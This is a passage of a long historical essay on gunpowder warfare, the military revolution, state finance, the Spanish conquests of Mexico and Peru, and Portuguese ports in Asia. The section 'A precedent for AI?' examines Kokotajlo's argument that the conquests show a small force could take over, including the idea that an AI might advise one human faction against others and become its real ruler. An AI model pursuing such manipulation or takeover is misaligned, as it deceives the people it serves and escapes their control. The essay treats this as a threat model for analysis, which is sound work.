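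These dates give a range of six to twenty-seven years. About fifteen is a reasonable estimate, since Padua was a major city and faced one of the largest siege trains of the age. Across Europe as a whole, attackers with good artillery had the upper hand for longer, about sixty years, counting from 1449–50, when French guns helped drive the English out of Normandy. France's own monopoly was even shorter, because its rivals could hire gun founders and buy bronze.

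### Why China built smaller guns

China had guns first, and for a long time it used them more. Ming armies had around 120,000 gun-bearing units in about 1400, according to the historian Tonio Andrade (2016), when Europeans seldom used guns in field battles. Yet Chinese guns stayed small while European ones grew enormous. Andrade rejects older explanations based on a Confucian dislike of war and foreign inventions, pointing out that many Confucian scholars became generals or experimented with weapons. He thinks walls may be part of the reason.

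Long before gunpowder, Chinese builders were making city walls about ten times as thick as those of medieval Europe. The Ming wall of Xi'an is 15 to 18 metres thick at the base, with sloping sides and a core of rammed earth. Andrade judges that even the most powerful European siege guns would have had little effect on such walls. Europeans redesigned their own fortresses along similar lines around 1500.

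This account of incentives is persuasive. A European ruler who paid for a slightly better gun could break into a few more castles, which helped to pay for the next improvement. In China a gun had to be many times better before it could breach a major city's walls. Smaller improvements brought no return against walls, though guns that killed soldiers were worth buying straight away.

The walls are only part of the explanation, though. *Military innovation and intrastate warfare* (Noordam, 2021) shows that Chinese founders were already making heavier guns before Portuguese cannon reached them in the early sixteenth century. The Chinese eagerly copied the Portuguese designs, and by mid-century they were firing the new guns at fortifications and siege equipment, targets previously left to catapults and large crossbows. Noordam suggests that the effect stayed limited because rebels and raiders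 were an irregular threat and the government did not keep up its response between emergencies.

A city with thick walls could still fall. In 1645 the Qing dynasty's armies, then conquering China, besieged Jiangyin with plenty of European-style cannon but achieved little at first. They took the city after their gunners worked out better siege tactics.

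## Did gunpowder decide which states rose?

By the time Jiangyin fell in 1645, every large state in Europe and Asia had guns, so owning them cannot explain why some of those states grew while others shrank or disappeared. Many historians look instead to the military revolution, the thesis that gunpowder warfare transformed European armies and states in the early modern period. They have argued about it for seventy years and disagree on the dates and on whether new armies created stronger states or the other way around.

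### The military revolution

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, proposed the thesis in a lecture in Belfast in 1955 and dated the revolution to 1560–1660. He began with drill. A musketeer of about 1600 could fire roughly once a minute, and half of his attempts misfired. Dutch commanders therefore arranged their men in ranks. The front rank fired and walked to the rear to reload while the next rank stepped up, so six ranks could deliver a volley every ten seconds. This worked only if every man knew his part, and a ruler who had paid for months of training had good reason to keep the men on through the winter.

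As DeVries (1992) recounts in *Early modern military technology*, Roberts also argued that standing armies allowed rulers such as Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden to run several campaigns at once. Wars grew larger and put heavier burdens on society, and Roberts concluded that only a modern state, with regular taxes and officials, could support them.

Drill is a doubtful starting point. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, the economic historian Hoffman (2011) notes that the Japanese used volley fire about twenty years before western Europeans did. Geoffrey Parker objected in 1976 that the Spanish army, which Roberts had left out, was already well organised and trained in the sixteenth century. At Nördlingen in southern Germany in 1634, Spanish and imperial troops in supposedly outdated deep formations beat the Swedes, who fought in thin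 lines.

In 1988 Parker published his own version, which relied more on the *trace italienne*. He argued that armies had to grow to besiege and garrison so many of these angled fortresses. The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes Parker's further claim that the new methods of war let Europeans conquer much of the world.

Parker's argument depends on how fast armies grew, and the figures are unreliable. He estimated that the Spanish army grew from about 150,000 men in the 1550s to 300,000 in the 1630s, and the French army from 50,000 to 150,000. Philip IV of Spain claimed 300,000 regulars and 500,000 militia in 1625, but these were paper strengths, and officers often enrolled imaginary men to collect their pay. John Lynn estimated that the French army had about 125,000 real soldiers at its peak in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), compared with 200,000 on paper. David Parrott, who studied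 the French army's administration, found no significant growth in the period when the fortresses spread. DeVries reports that Parrott described "an almost complete failure" to meet the demands of running armies.

Growth over the longer period is much clearer. The economists Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, use these figures for armies, in thousands of soldiers and without navies:

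| | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43 | 224 | 183 |
| Spain | 145 | 37 | 64 |
| England (later Britain) | 41 | 76 | 79 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Russia | no figure | 52 | 408 |
| Ottoman Empire | 90 | 130 | 120 |

Even these figures are uncertain. Other estimates put the French army of the early 1700s at 340,000 to 400,000. The difference may be because 1700 itself was a year of peace.

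In 1991, Jeremy Black dated the main change to after 1660 and attributed it to politics. He argued that rulers who had gained firmer control at home could afford larger armies, and their rivals then had to follow. Parker's figures for the French army fit Black's date better than Parker's. They fall to 100,000 men in the 1650s before rising to 400,000 in the 1700s, nearly two centuries after Italian engineers developed the bastion. Spain also counts against the idea that big armies build strong states. I. A. A. Thompson argued that its military growth helped to ruin the economy and left the government weaker against rebellious regions.

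Clifford Rogers proposed several military revolutions separated by slower change. Infantry improved in the fourteenth century, artillery in the fifteenth and fortresses in the sixteenth. Firearms then changed rapidly between 1580 and 1630, and armies grew rapidly between 1650 and 1715. This scheme fits the record of sieges better than a single revolution does, though critics object that something lasting four centuries is hardly a revolution. It also helps explain why no state stayed ahead. The English gained from archers and the French from siege guns, but those skills did little to help either state pay for an army of 200,000.

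### Gunpowder empires

Some historians gave guns a more direct role outside western Europe. In 1974 Marshall Hodgson grouped the Ottoman Empire, Safavid Iran and Mughal India as "gunpowder empires". To explain how such empires formed, William McNeill argued that a ruler who monopolised heavy artillery could knock down the castles of local lords and unite a larger territory. No western European ruler managed this, he thought, because the best gun-founders worked in the Low Countries, which France and the Habsburgs divided between them.

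Two battles seem to support the idea. At Chaldiran in 1514, the Ottomans placed cannon and musketeers among a line of carts and destroyed a cavalry charge by the Safavid shah, Ismail I. At Panipat in 1526, Babur, a prince from Central Asia, employed an Ottoman gunnery expert and arranged his carts the same way, with mounted archers on the wings. He beat the larger army of the sultan of Delhi, which had no guns, and founded the Mughal Empire.

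However, the thesis fits only the Mughals well, because the Ottomans and the Safavids had both conquered their core territories before they had many firearms. Ismail built the Safavid empire with cavalry. After Chaldiran the Ottomans occupied his capital, Tabriz, but could not sustain an army so far from home. Within two years Ismail had 8,000 musketeers. Even so, most Iranian soldiers kept using swords, lances and bows into the eighteenth century, and the dynasty lasted more than two hundred years.

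Babur's guns did not secure his conquest either. His son Humayun inherited them but by 1540 had lost northern India to Sher Shah, an Afghan rival. The Mughals took fifteen years to get Delhi back. McNeill's mechanism may help explain how emperors kept local lords obedient, but it is a poor explanation of how most of these empires began.

### Parity between China and Europe

Tonio Andrade finds that Europe led China in guns twice, with a long period of near equality in between. The first lead came in the late 1400s, before Portuguese ships reached China in the 1510s, with an improved European cannon that he calls the classic gun. It was much lighter than Chinese guns, according to *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Imperial & Global Forum's review of his book.

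China closed most of that gap by copying. Andrade, in a passage quoted by the book site Bookish.Asia, writes that it copied Portuguese cannon in the early 1500s, Japanese and Portuguese arquebuses (light muskets) in the middle of the century, and better Western artillery in the 1600s. He calls the years from about 1550 to 1700 an age of parity. In 1662 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong (Koxinga) drove the Dutch from Taiwan, and in the 1680s Qing armies forced the Russians out of a fort on the Amur river. Europeans kept an advantage in warships and fortresses. The main Dutch fort on Taiwan, which had bastions, held out for nine months with fewer than 2,000 soldiers against an army more than ten times as large.

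The second lead opened in the eighteenth century. In Black's summary in a *Book Review*, Andrade attributes it partly to China getting out of practice during the "Great Qing Peace of 1760 to 1839". European states fought each other through most of those years.

Hoffman thinks China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire fell behind earlier, by the late seventeenth century at the latest. Part of his evidence is that gun-founders and officers went from Europe to Asia to sell their skills, and seldom the other way. Jesuit missionaries helped both Ming and Qing emperors make cannon, although the Jesuits knew the subject only from books. Chinese craftsmen could cast metal at least as well as Europeans, but they lacked the results of European design and testing.

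Both accounts can be largely right. A state that copies the latest gun may win its next war while still relying on foreigners for the gun after that. The Qing could keep copying as long as they looked for better guns, but the long peace removed most of their reason to look.

### Hoffman's tournament

Competition among European states is not enough to explain their better weapons, though it is the usual explanation. Hoffman points out that French farmers also competed, yet their productivity barely grew, and that rival states in eighteenth-century south-east Asia and nineteenth-century Latin America did not produce innovative armies. He developed a fuller explanation in later work, including a 2015 book, by modelling war as a tournament.

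Two rulers want a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. Each decides whether to go to war, at a fixed cost b. If only one does, he takes the prize unopposed. If both do, they choose amounts of military effort, z₁ and z₂, at unit costs c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is lower. These unit costs are political as well as technical, since a ruler who can tax easily can raise the same army with less trouble than one who must bargain with his nobles.

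Ruler 1's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so he expects to gain

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected winnings:

Pz₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁  and  Pz₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂.

Adding these equations gives a total effort of P/(c₁ + c₂). Dividing one by the other gives z₁/z₂ = c₂/c₁, so ruler 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Ruler 2 can expect P × c₁²/(c₁ + c₂)² after paying for his effort but before paying b. He therefore fights only if

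P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and going to war costs 10.

| Rivals | c₁ | c₂ | Smallest prize worth a war | Total effort | Ruler 1's chance in a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, with low costs | 1 | 1.5 | 62.5 | 40 | 60% |
| Unequal | 1 | 3 | 160 | no war | no war |
| Close, with high costs | 10 | 15 | 62.5 | 4 | 60% |

When the rivals are closely matched and their costs are low, each spends 24 on effort, which buys 24 units for ruler 1 but only 16 for ruler 2. After all costs, ruler 1 expects to gain 26 and ruler 2 expects to gain 6, so both are willing to fight. If ruler 2's unit cost rises to 3, he would expect to lose 3.75 by fighting, so he doesn't fight. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the rulers just as willing to fight but cuts their effort to a tenth, so rivals can fight often without learning much.

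Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Each unit of effort gives rulers another chance to find a better weapon or tactic, and later rulers can start from the best one found so far. As a simpler version of his model, suppose each unit has a 1 per cent chance of producing a useful improvement. A war with 40 units of effort then produces at least one improvement about a third of the time, while a war with 4 units does so about 4 per cent of the time. Effort also yields more when there is more left to discover, as there was with gunpowder but not with cavalry, which had been used for centuries. Rulers who mainly fought nomadic horsemen also learned less about guns, because early guns were of little use against them.

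China is the hardest case for the model. Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* describes a country that fought and innovated far more than older histories recognised. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Andrade 2016) draws on such research to criticise both Hoffman's model and Ian Morris's measure of social development. The criticism applies most to any general claim that China was too large and peaceful to improve its guns. But the timing of Chinese progress fits the model rather well. China kept up while it fought the Japanese in Korea and during the Qing conquest that followed, and fell behind once the Qing had no close rival left.

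### Cheaper guns

Prices give Hoffman a way to check whether weapons really improved. If a gun gets cheaper faster than the labour, metal and fuel used to make it, its makers have become more productive. Let p be the price of the weapon and w the combined cost of its inputs. Hoffman estimated

ln(p/w) = a − bt,

where t is the year, a is a constant, and b is now the yearly rate of productivity growth.

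Productivity in French artillery production grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1463 and 1785, enough to reduce the cost of a cannon, relative to its inputs, by about 85 per cent over the period. Part of the saving came from replacing bronze with cast iron. Long-run growth in pre-industrial economies seldom exceeded 0.1 per cent a year. English cannon-makers achieved 1.4 per cent a year between 1382 and 1439, and English pistol-makers 0.8 per cent between 1556 and 1706. The fastest growth was in early handguns in Frankfurt, at 3 per cent a year from 1399 to 1431, because metalworkers learned to use less copper.

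French muskets improved by only 0.1 per cent a year on this measure, which Hoffman could not distinguish from zero. But the measure leaves out quality. The French infantry fired about 0.2 successful shots per man per minute in 1600, counting the many men who carried pikes, and 2 by 1750. The flintlock, which struck its own spark, explains only about 13 per cent of the gain. Soldiers also got ramrods and paper cartridges, which sped up loading, and bayonets, which turned a musket into a short pike and let every infantryman carry a gun. If shots were equally deadly in both years, Lanchester's square law implies that the army of 1750 could have fought an army of 1600 about three times its size to a draw.

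Comparable figures from Asia are scarce. Hoffman uses two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, and finds that muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in France or England, relative to the price of food. He warns that the more expensive gun may have been a special model. Food was also cheaper in China, which raises that ratio. In silver, the Chinese muskets cost about two to five times as much as English ones. Two prices cannot establish a general rule, but together with the one-way movement of experts they make a European lead in production likely by the early seventeenth century. The battles of Andrade's age of parity show that such a lead might matter little on a distant battlefield.

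### Taxes and victory

Cheaper guns help whoever can buy them, and European rulers could buy a great many. According to an EH.Net review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, these rulers' ability to raise revenue is a key part of his explanation. They collected much more per head than rulers elsewhere and spent it on war.

Gennaioli and Voth examine why only some rulers learned to do this. In their model, a ruler can raise more revenue by taking tax collection away from local lords, but he has to fight them or buy them off. When money has little effect on who wins wars, this is hardly worthwhile, because a poorer neighbour has almost even odds of seizing the extra revenue. When money matters a great deal, a ruler with few internal opponents gains by building a stronger state. A ruler of a divided country may do better not to try, since he would meet strong resistance to reform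 and probably still lose the war.

They tested whether money mattered in 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650 it won more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage, to as much as three times the poorer side's. Population differences had no consistent effect. This supports Black's later date for the decisive change, although money may have mattered earlier in ways that battle results do not capture, as it did when Siena ran out of funds for a relief army.

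The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks on the graph. Only 38 battles before 1650 had enough data for the full calculation, compared with 215 afterwards. The estimated effect of revenue rises from 0.45 to 0.62, but the margin of error is much larger than that difference. Victory also brought in money. After Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, its salaried officials more than doubled the province's taxes. Gennaioli and Voth therefore present their results as correlations that fit the model and don't claim to have isolated a cause.

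States diverged in how much revenue they could raise. In 1500 the English government collected the equivalent of about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages per head each year, and by 1780 it collected 15.5. The Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5 over the same period. Yet the Ottomans had started with an advantage in firearms and organisation. Their janissaries, a permanent infantry corps, were using guns by the 1440s, well before most European rulers had standing armies. The corps later became powerful enough to block reforms that threatened its position.

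Among states that all had guns, the ability to pay for and organise them mattered more than the guns themselves. In Hoffman's equations, if a better foundry halves the cost of effort for both rulers, total effort doubles and the odds of winning stay the same. A ruler improves his odds only by lowering his own cost more than his rival does, and good designs were much easier to copy than a working tax system. Guns still mattered a great deal, because they helped make war too expensive for weak governments to keep up. They also gave the surviving European states weapons and skills that opponents outside the competition often lacked.

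Poland had cannon, muskets and some of the best cavalry in Europe. But any member of its assembly of nobles could block a reform, and the state's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

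## How did a few hundred Spaniards bring down empires?

European armies had improved their weapons over centuries of war against neighbours who soon copied each advance. In the Americas they met large states whose people had never seen horses, steel or guns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 13 horses and a few cannon, and in less than two and a half years he overthrew the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro attacked the still larger Inca Empire with 168 men.

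### Mexico, 1519–1521

On his way inland, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, whose independent state was an old enemy of the Aztecs. According to HistoryNet, a small Tlaxcalan party feigned a retreat and drew the Spaniards towards a hidden army of some 3,000, though the conquistadors' figures are approximations at best. The Spaniards held out through several battles but could not quickly replace their losses. The Tlaxcalan leaders then decided the strangers would be more useful as allies.

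In November Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him for some months. Cortés had come in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who in 1520 sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés beat it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his lieutenant Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and several hundred Spaniards died as they fled along a causeway at night.

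Cortés returned in May 1521 with far more help. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) puts Cortés's final army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Cortés also had 13 boats, which Tlaxcalan porters had carried over the mountains in pieces. The boats drove off the Aztec canoes and helped cut the city's supplies of food and water. Tenochtitlan fell in August after nearly three months.

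### Peru, from 1532

The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro arrived. He was camped outside the town of Cajamarca with an army of as many as 80,000, according to Military History Now's *The Battle of Cajamarca* (2024). His soldiers fought mainly with clubs, spears and slings. Atahualpa's spies had told him the Spaniards were ordinary men. Spanish sources cited in *Battle of Cajamarca* suggest he meant to recruit a few of them and take their guns and horses for his own armies.

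On 16 November Atahualpa entered the town's walled square with perhaps 6,000 attendants, most of them lightly armed or unarmed. Pizarro's men were hiding in the surrounding buildings. According to the eyewitness account in HistoryCentral's *Capture of an Inca King*, Pizarro reached Atahualpa's litter with four men and seized him by the arm. Then the guns fired, the horsemen charged, and the fleeing crowd broke down part of the wall. The Spaniards killed about 2,000 people, possibly more, and apparently lost no soldiers. The army outside the town never attacked.

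Pizarro held Atahualpa for eight months, collected a roomful of gold as ransom, and then executed him. He took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions and installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, mostly in mountain gorges where horses could not charge, but they failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

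### How much could the weapons explain?

Guns contributed little to the Spanish conquests. Pizarro had only a dozen, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, and they were slow to load, although the noise frightened people. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) cites the military historian John Guilmartin's view that the Spanish "could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder". Steel mattered much more, because Spanish swords cut through quilted armour and their opponents' clubs rarely killed a man in mail and a steel helmet.

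The historian Matthew Restall considers the long steel sword the decisive weapon. A reviewer of his book in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) agrees about the sword but thinks Restall underrates the mounted lancer. Roman armies already had iron swords, helmets and cavalry fifteen centuries earlier. The Spaniards' edge was large because an ocean had kept very old inventions from reaching the Americas, not because Europe had made a sudden technological leap.

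Lanchester's laws give a rough idea of how large the Spaniards' advantage had to be. The table shows how many opponents each Spaniard had to be worth for a draw, on a narrow front (linear law) and in the open (square law). The figures for Tenochtitlan assume that the Spaniards had 80,000 allies against 100,000 Aztec defenders, and that the allies fought as well as the Aztecs.

| Fight | Linear law | Square law |
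|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 168 against 6,000 in the square | 36 | 1,300 |
| Cajamarca, 168 against an army of 80,000 | 476 | 227,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1,000 Spaniards alone | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, with the 80,000 allies | 20 | 400 |
| Tenochtitlan, with those 80,000 on the Aztec side | 180 | 32,400 |

A figure of 36 is more plausible than it looks. If a Spaniard struck down opponents six times as fast as an Inca soldier would have, and was six times as hard to kill, he was worth 6 × 6 = 36 Inca soldiers. A smaller advantage would have been enough at Cajamarca, because most of the people in the square could not fight back. Surprise can also outweigh numbers in the equations. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* shows that attackers with suitable tactics can beat defenders who have more men and better weapons overall.

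But no weapon of 1532 made one man a match for 476 others, so superior arms cannot explain why an army of 80,000 stood by. Its commander was a hostage, and an attack might have killed him. The army may also have been much smaller. When the Portuguese defended the Indian port of Cochin in 1504, some chroniclers gave the attackers 80,000 men, but de Jesus thinks there were 5,000 at most.

At Tenochtitlan most of the fighting took place on causeways and in streets, so the linear figures fit better. Steel could plausibly have made a man worth 20 opponents there, but 100 is doubtful and 180 more so. Cortés's defeat in 1520 supports this, since he had at least as many Spaniards in the city then as when he won in 1521, with the same weapons but only a few thousand allies. The comparison is imperfect because by 1521 he also had the boats, and smallpox had struck the city.

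### Allies, captive rulers and smallpox

Restall and other recent historians think the usual question about the conquest is misleading. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight of their books, which examine how numerous groups came to fight on the same side. Stefan Rinke, for example, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the region's peoples, in which the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Restall now regrets his own phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

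In *Myths of military revolution*, J. C. Sharman extends the argument beyond the Americas. He argues that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution depended on local support and on deference to powerful Asian and African states, and that new ways of fighting contributed very little. This is persuasive about drill and cannon but less so about steel and horses, which help explain why the Tlaxcalans wanted the foreigners as allies even though there were so few of them.

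Division also weakened the defenders directly, as in Lanchester's example of the army caught in two halves. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that dividing an army can change who wins. A force outnumbered two to one but three times as effective per head would lose to the whole enemy army, but if it fights two equal halves one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left. More generally, splitting an army into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N.

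Capturing a ruler was useful for a related reason. About 100,000 ethnic Incas governed 8 to 10 million people (Lakeman 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). Orders already passed from a very small group to a large population with little say in them, so a foreigner who controlled the ruler could use the same system for a while. The Maya of Yucatán, by contrast, had no single ruler to seize. The Spaniards needed about twenty years to subdue most of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

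Smallpox had different effects in the two empires. It reached Mexico in 1520, probably with the force sent to arrest Cortés. By then he had made his alliance with Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor and many of Tenochtitlan's defenders, but it also killed Cortés's allies. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the reigning Inca and his heir, and the war between Atahualpa and his brother followed.

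Disease therefore probably did more to bring down the Incas than the Aztecs. In both countries it also helped the Spaniards stay, since repeated epidemics killed most of the population over the next hundred years. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, summarizing Sharman's view, calls disease more decisive than military superiority in the Americas. The epidemics are a good reason to accept part of this claim, though it fits the creation of lasting colonies better than the campaigns themselves.

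Allies and germs would not have mattered if the Spaniards had been unable to cross the Atlantic. In a 1999 article that de Jesus cites, George Raudzens considered European advances at sea more important than those on land. Ships brought Cortés fresh men, horses and powder after his defeat in 1520, while neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could send an army to attack Cuba or Spain.

### Portuguese ports in Asia

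The Portuguese had good ships in the Indian Ocean but lacked the other advantages. Their opponents had steel and guns and had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. Afonso de Albuquerque, governor from 1509 to 1515, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and wanted to control trade by holding its main ports. He took Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510, Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511, and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

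The Portuguese advantage was mostly at sea. Portuguese builders made ships strong enough to fire heavy guns from their sides, while some Asian merchant ships were built without iron nails. On land, geography often helped as much as weapons. At Cochin in 1504, about 130 Portuguese and a small local army held off 5,000 attackers by forcing them through narrow gaps between rivers and swamps.

The advantage was smaller away from the water. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1547 a later governor landed 1,800 men near Broach, in north-western India, and advanced on about 5,000 troops of the Sultan of Gujarat. He turned back when he realised they were luring him away from his boats.

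Portuguese guns also spread quickly. In 1546 an official counted more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin, and two years later another complained to the king that "the entire world is full of firearms". De Jesus concludes that any general Portuguese superiority was limited to the first two decades of the century. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) draw a contrast with Peru in *Arms and the Asian*, arguing that Pizarro's 168 men and their horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire.

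### A precedent for AI?

Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, argues from these conquests that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally take over a large region. The conquistadors started with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about their opponents and fought one another along the way. Kokotajlo thinks their weapons were better, though not overwhelmingly so. He concludes that an AI takeover is less implausible than many people assume. He is disputing a common argument that a power-seeking AI, starting in a laboratory with little money and no army, would need almost magical technology to take over the world because it would have to become stronger than everyone else combined.

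Kokotajlo credits strategy and diplomacy with much of the Spaniards' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. The Spaniards had gained experience in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while Atahualpa had never dealt with such people. Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once. Kokotajlo says that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was indigenous. An AI might similarly advise one human faction against the others and gradually become its real ruler.

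The Spaniards' advantage may have been more than "modest". Kokotajlo points out that many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good. This suggests that cotton stopped most Aztec weapons, but it did not stop steel swords, so the Spaniards still had a large advantage in close combat.

Other critics stressed disease. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In reply to readers, he noted that Cortés had got far before smallpox arrived and that Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic. Arithmetic partly supports him, since a force outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one after disease kills nine in ten of its opponents. But this calculation leaves out political effects. An epidemic that kills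 an emperor and his heir can also split the government, as it did in Peru.

This argument relies too heavily on Albuquerque. He took ports that his fleet could supply and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. His career is good evidence that a thousand men could control valuable trade routes without the help of an epidemic, but weak evidence that 500 could have conquered Mexico without one.

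The objection that local people did most of the fighting partly supports Kokotajlo's account, in which recruiting them is central. But it does mean that the army that took Tenochtitlan was not small. His better evidence is that the Spaniards afterwards broke their treaties and ruled former allies and enemies alike. The conquerors' base in Europe is a harder problem for him. He replies that neither kingdom sent anything like its full strength and that Cortés had to defeat troops sent to stop him. But those troops came by ship from a Spanish colony, and most of them then joined Cortés's army.

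### The expeditions that failed

Someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. He denies picking his cases to suit the argument, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He also says he predicted a third example from the same period before he had heard of Albuquerque. The prediction is some evidence of a pattern, though he was looking for a success when he found Albuquerque.

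Other European expeditions and colonies also failed, some of them in battle. In 1517, two years before Cortés set out, the Maya at Champotón killed about half of the Spaniards who landed there. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Pedro de Alvarado invaded the northern Inca lands in 1534. Dyck recounts that many of Alvarado's followers died in the Andean snow, and that he then found another Spaniard had already claimed Quito. The Welsers, German bankers who governed Venezuela from 1528, lost it in 1556. In Asia, a Chinese fleet crushed a Portuguese one in 1522.

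With Aden, that makes six failures against five successes (Mexico, Peru, Goa, Malacca and Hormuz). The lists are too informal to give a success rate, but they show that such expeditions did not usually win. Several of the failures had no empire to capture, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a small force finds one. Mexico and Peru are also not fully independent successes, because Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and both men benefited from their opponents' lack of steel, horses and immunity to Old World diseases.

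But a failed expedition rarely ended the threat. Pizarro had made two unsuccessful voyages before 1532. If each attempt on an empire has a 20 per cent chance of success, attackers who can try five times have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, chance of succeeding. This holds only if the defenders learn nothing between attempts and cannot strike back at the attackers' base. The Incas did learn, and by Manco's rebellion they were using captured horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, but the Spaniards were already in Cuzco.

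Kokotajlo's narrower claim still holds that a group does not need to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can recruit some of its opponents against the rest. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons for helping the people who later ruled them. His claim that a modest edge can be enough needs a qualification, because Subrahmanyam and Parker found that a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the technology. People who had already used and defended against similar AI systems for years would be closer to Gujarat's position than to Atahualpa's, unless one system were far ahead of the rest.

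## When did weapons give one side near-total superiority?

Cortés's soldiers fought mostly with swords and needed tens of thousands of allies to take one city. In three later periods, one side's weapons were so much better that it could destroy opponents who had little chance of hitting back. European armies had this advantage in the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, the United States had it from 1945 to 1949, when it held the world's only atomic bombs, and an American-led coalition had it when it crushed the Iraqi army in 1991. The power these weapons gave varied greatly and depended little on how destructive they were.

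### Steam, quinine and the telegraph

In *Imperialism and Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. The estimate overstates what European governments ruled because it counts former colonies such as the United States, but the increase was still very large. Headrick thinks other historians paid too much attention to why Europeans wanted colonies and too little to how they got them. The technologies he considers most important include rifles, steamships, quinine and the telegraph.

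Steam first made a large difference in the Opium War of 1839–1842 between Britain and China. Britain's East India Company sent an iron paddle steamer, the *Nemesis*. It was 56 metres long but needed less than two metres of water, so it could go up rivers too shallow for ordinary warships, even against the wind. Its two heavy guns swivelled to fire in any direction. In January 1841, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Hon. E.I. Co. Iron Steam Ship Nemesis*, the steamer and boats from four other ships destroyed Chinese war junks near the mouth of the Pearl River. In March the British took two steamers and four other vessels into a side channel that the Chinese had thought too shallow for foreign ships. Over three days they captured six forts and 105 guns and destroyed nine junks, with three of their own men wounded.

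Jennings, reviewing Adrian Marshall's history of the *Nemesis*, adds that the British planned better, with army, navy and company forces working closely together against a disorganised defence. In 1842 steamers helped bring the British fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where it could block the canal that carried grain to Beijing. The emperor then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Britain won these terms without trying to conquer China.

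In tropical Africa, Europeans first had to survive disease, which killed more than half of them on some early nineteenth-century expeditions to the interior, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article that Headrick published in 1979. Malaria was the worst disease. Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, prevented most of the deaths if people took it before they fell ill. In 1854, before anyone knew that mosquitoes carried malaria, a naval surgeon named William Baikie gave the crew of a steamer on the Niger quinine every day for nearly four months, and no European died.

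The telegraph helped governments use the forces they had. In the 1830s a letter from London could take six months to reach India. By the 1870s a telegram took a few hours, so ministers could send soldiers from one colony to put down a revolt in another.

### Breech-loaders and the Maxim gun

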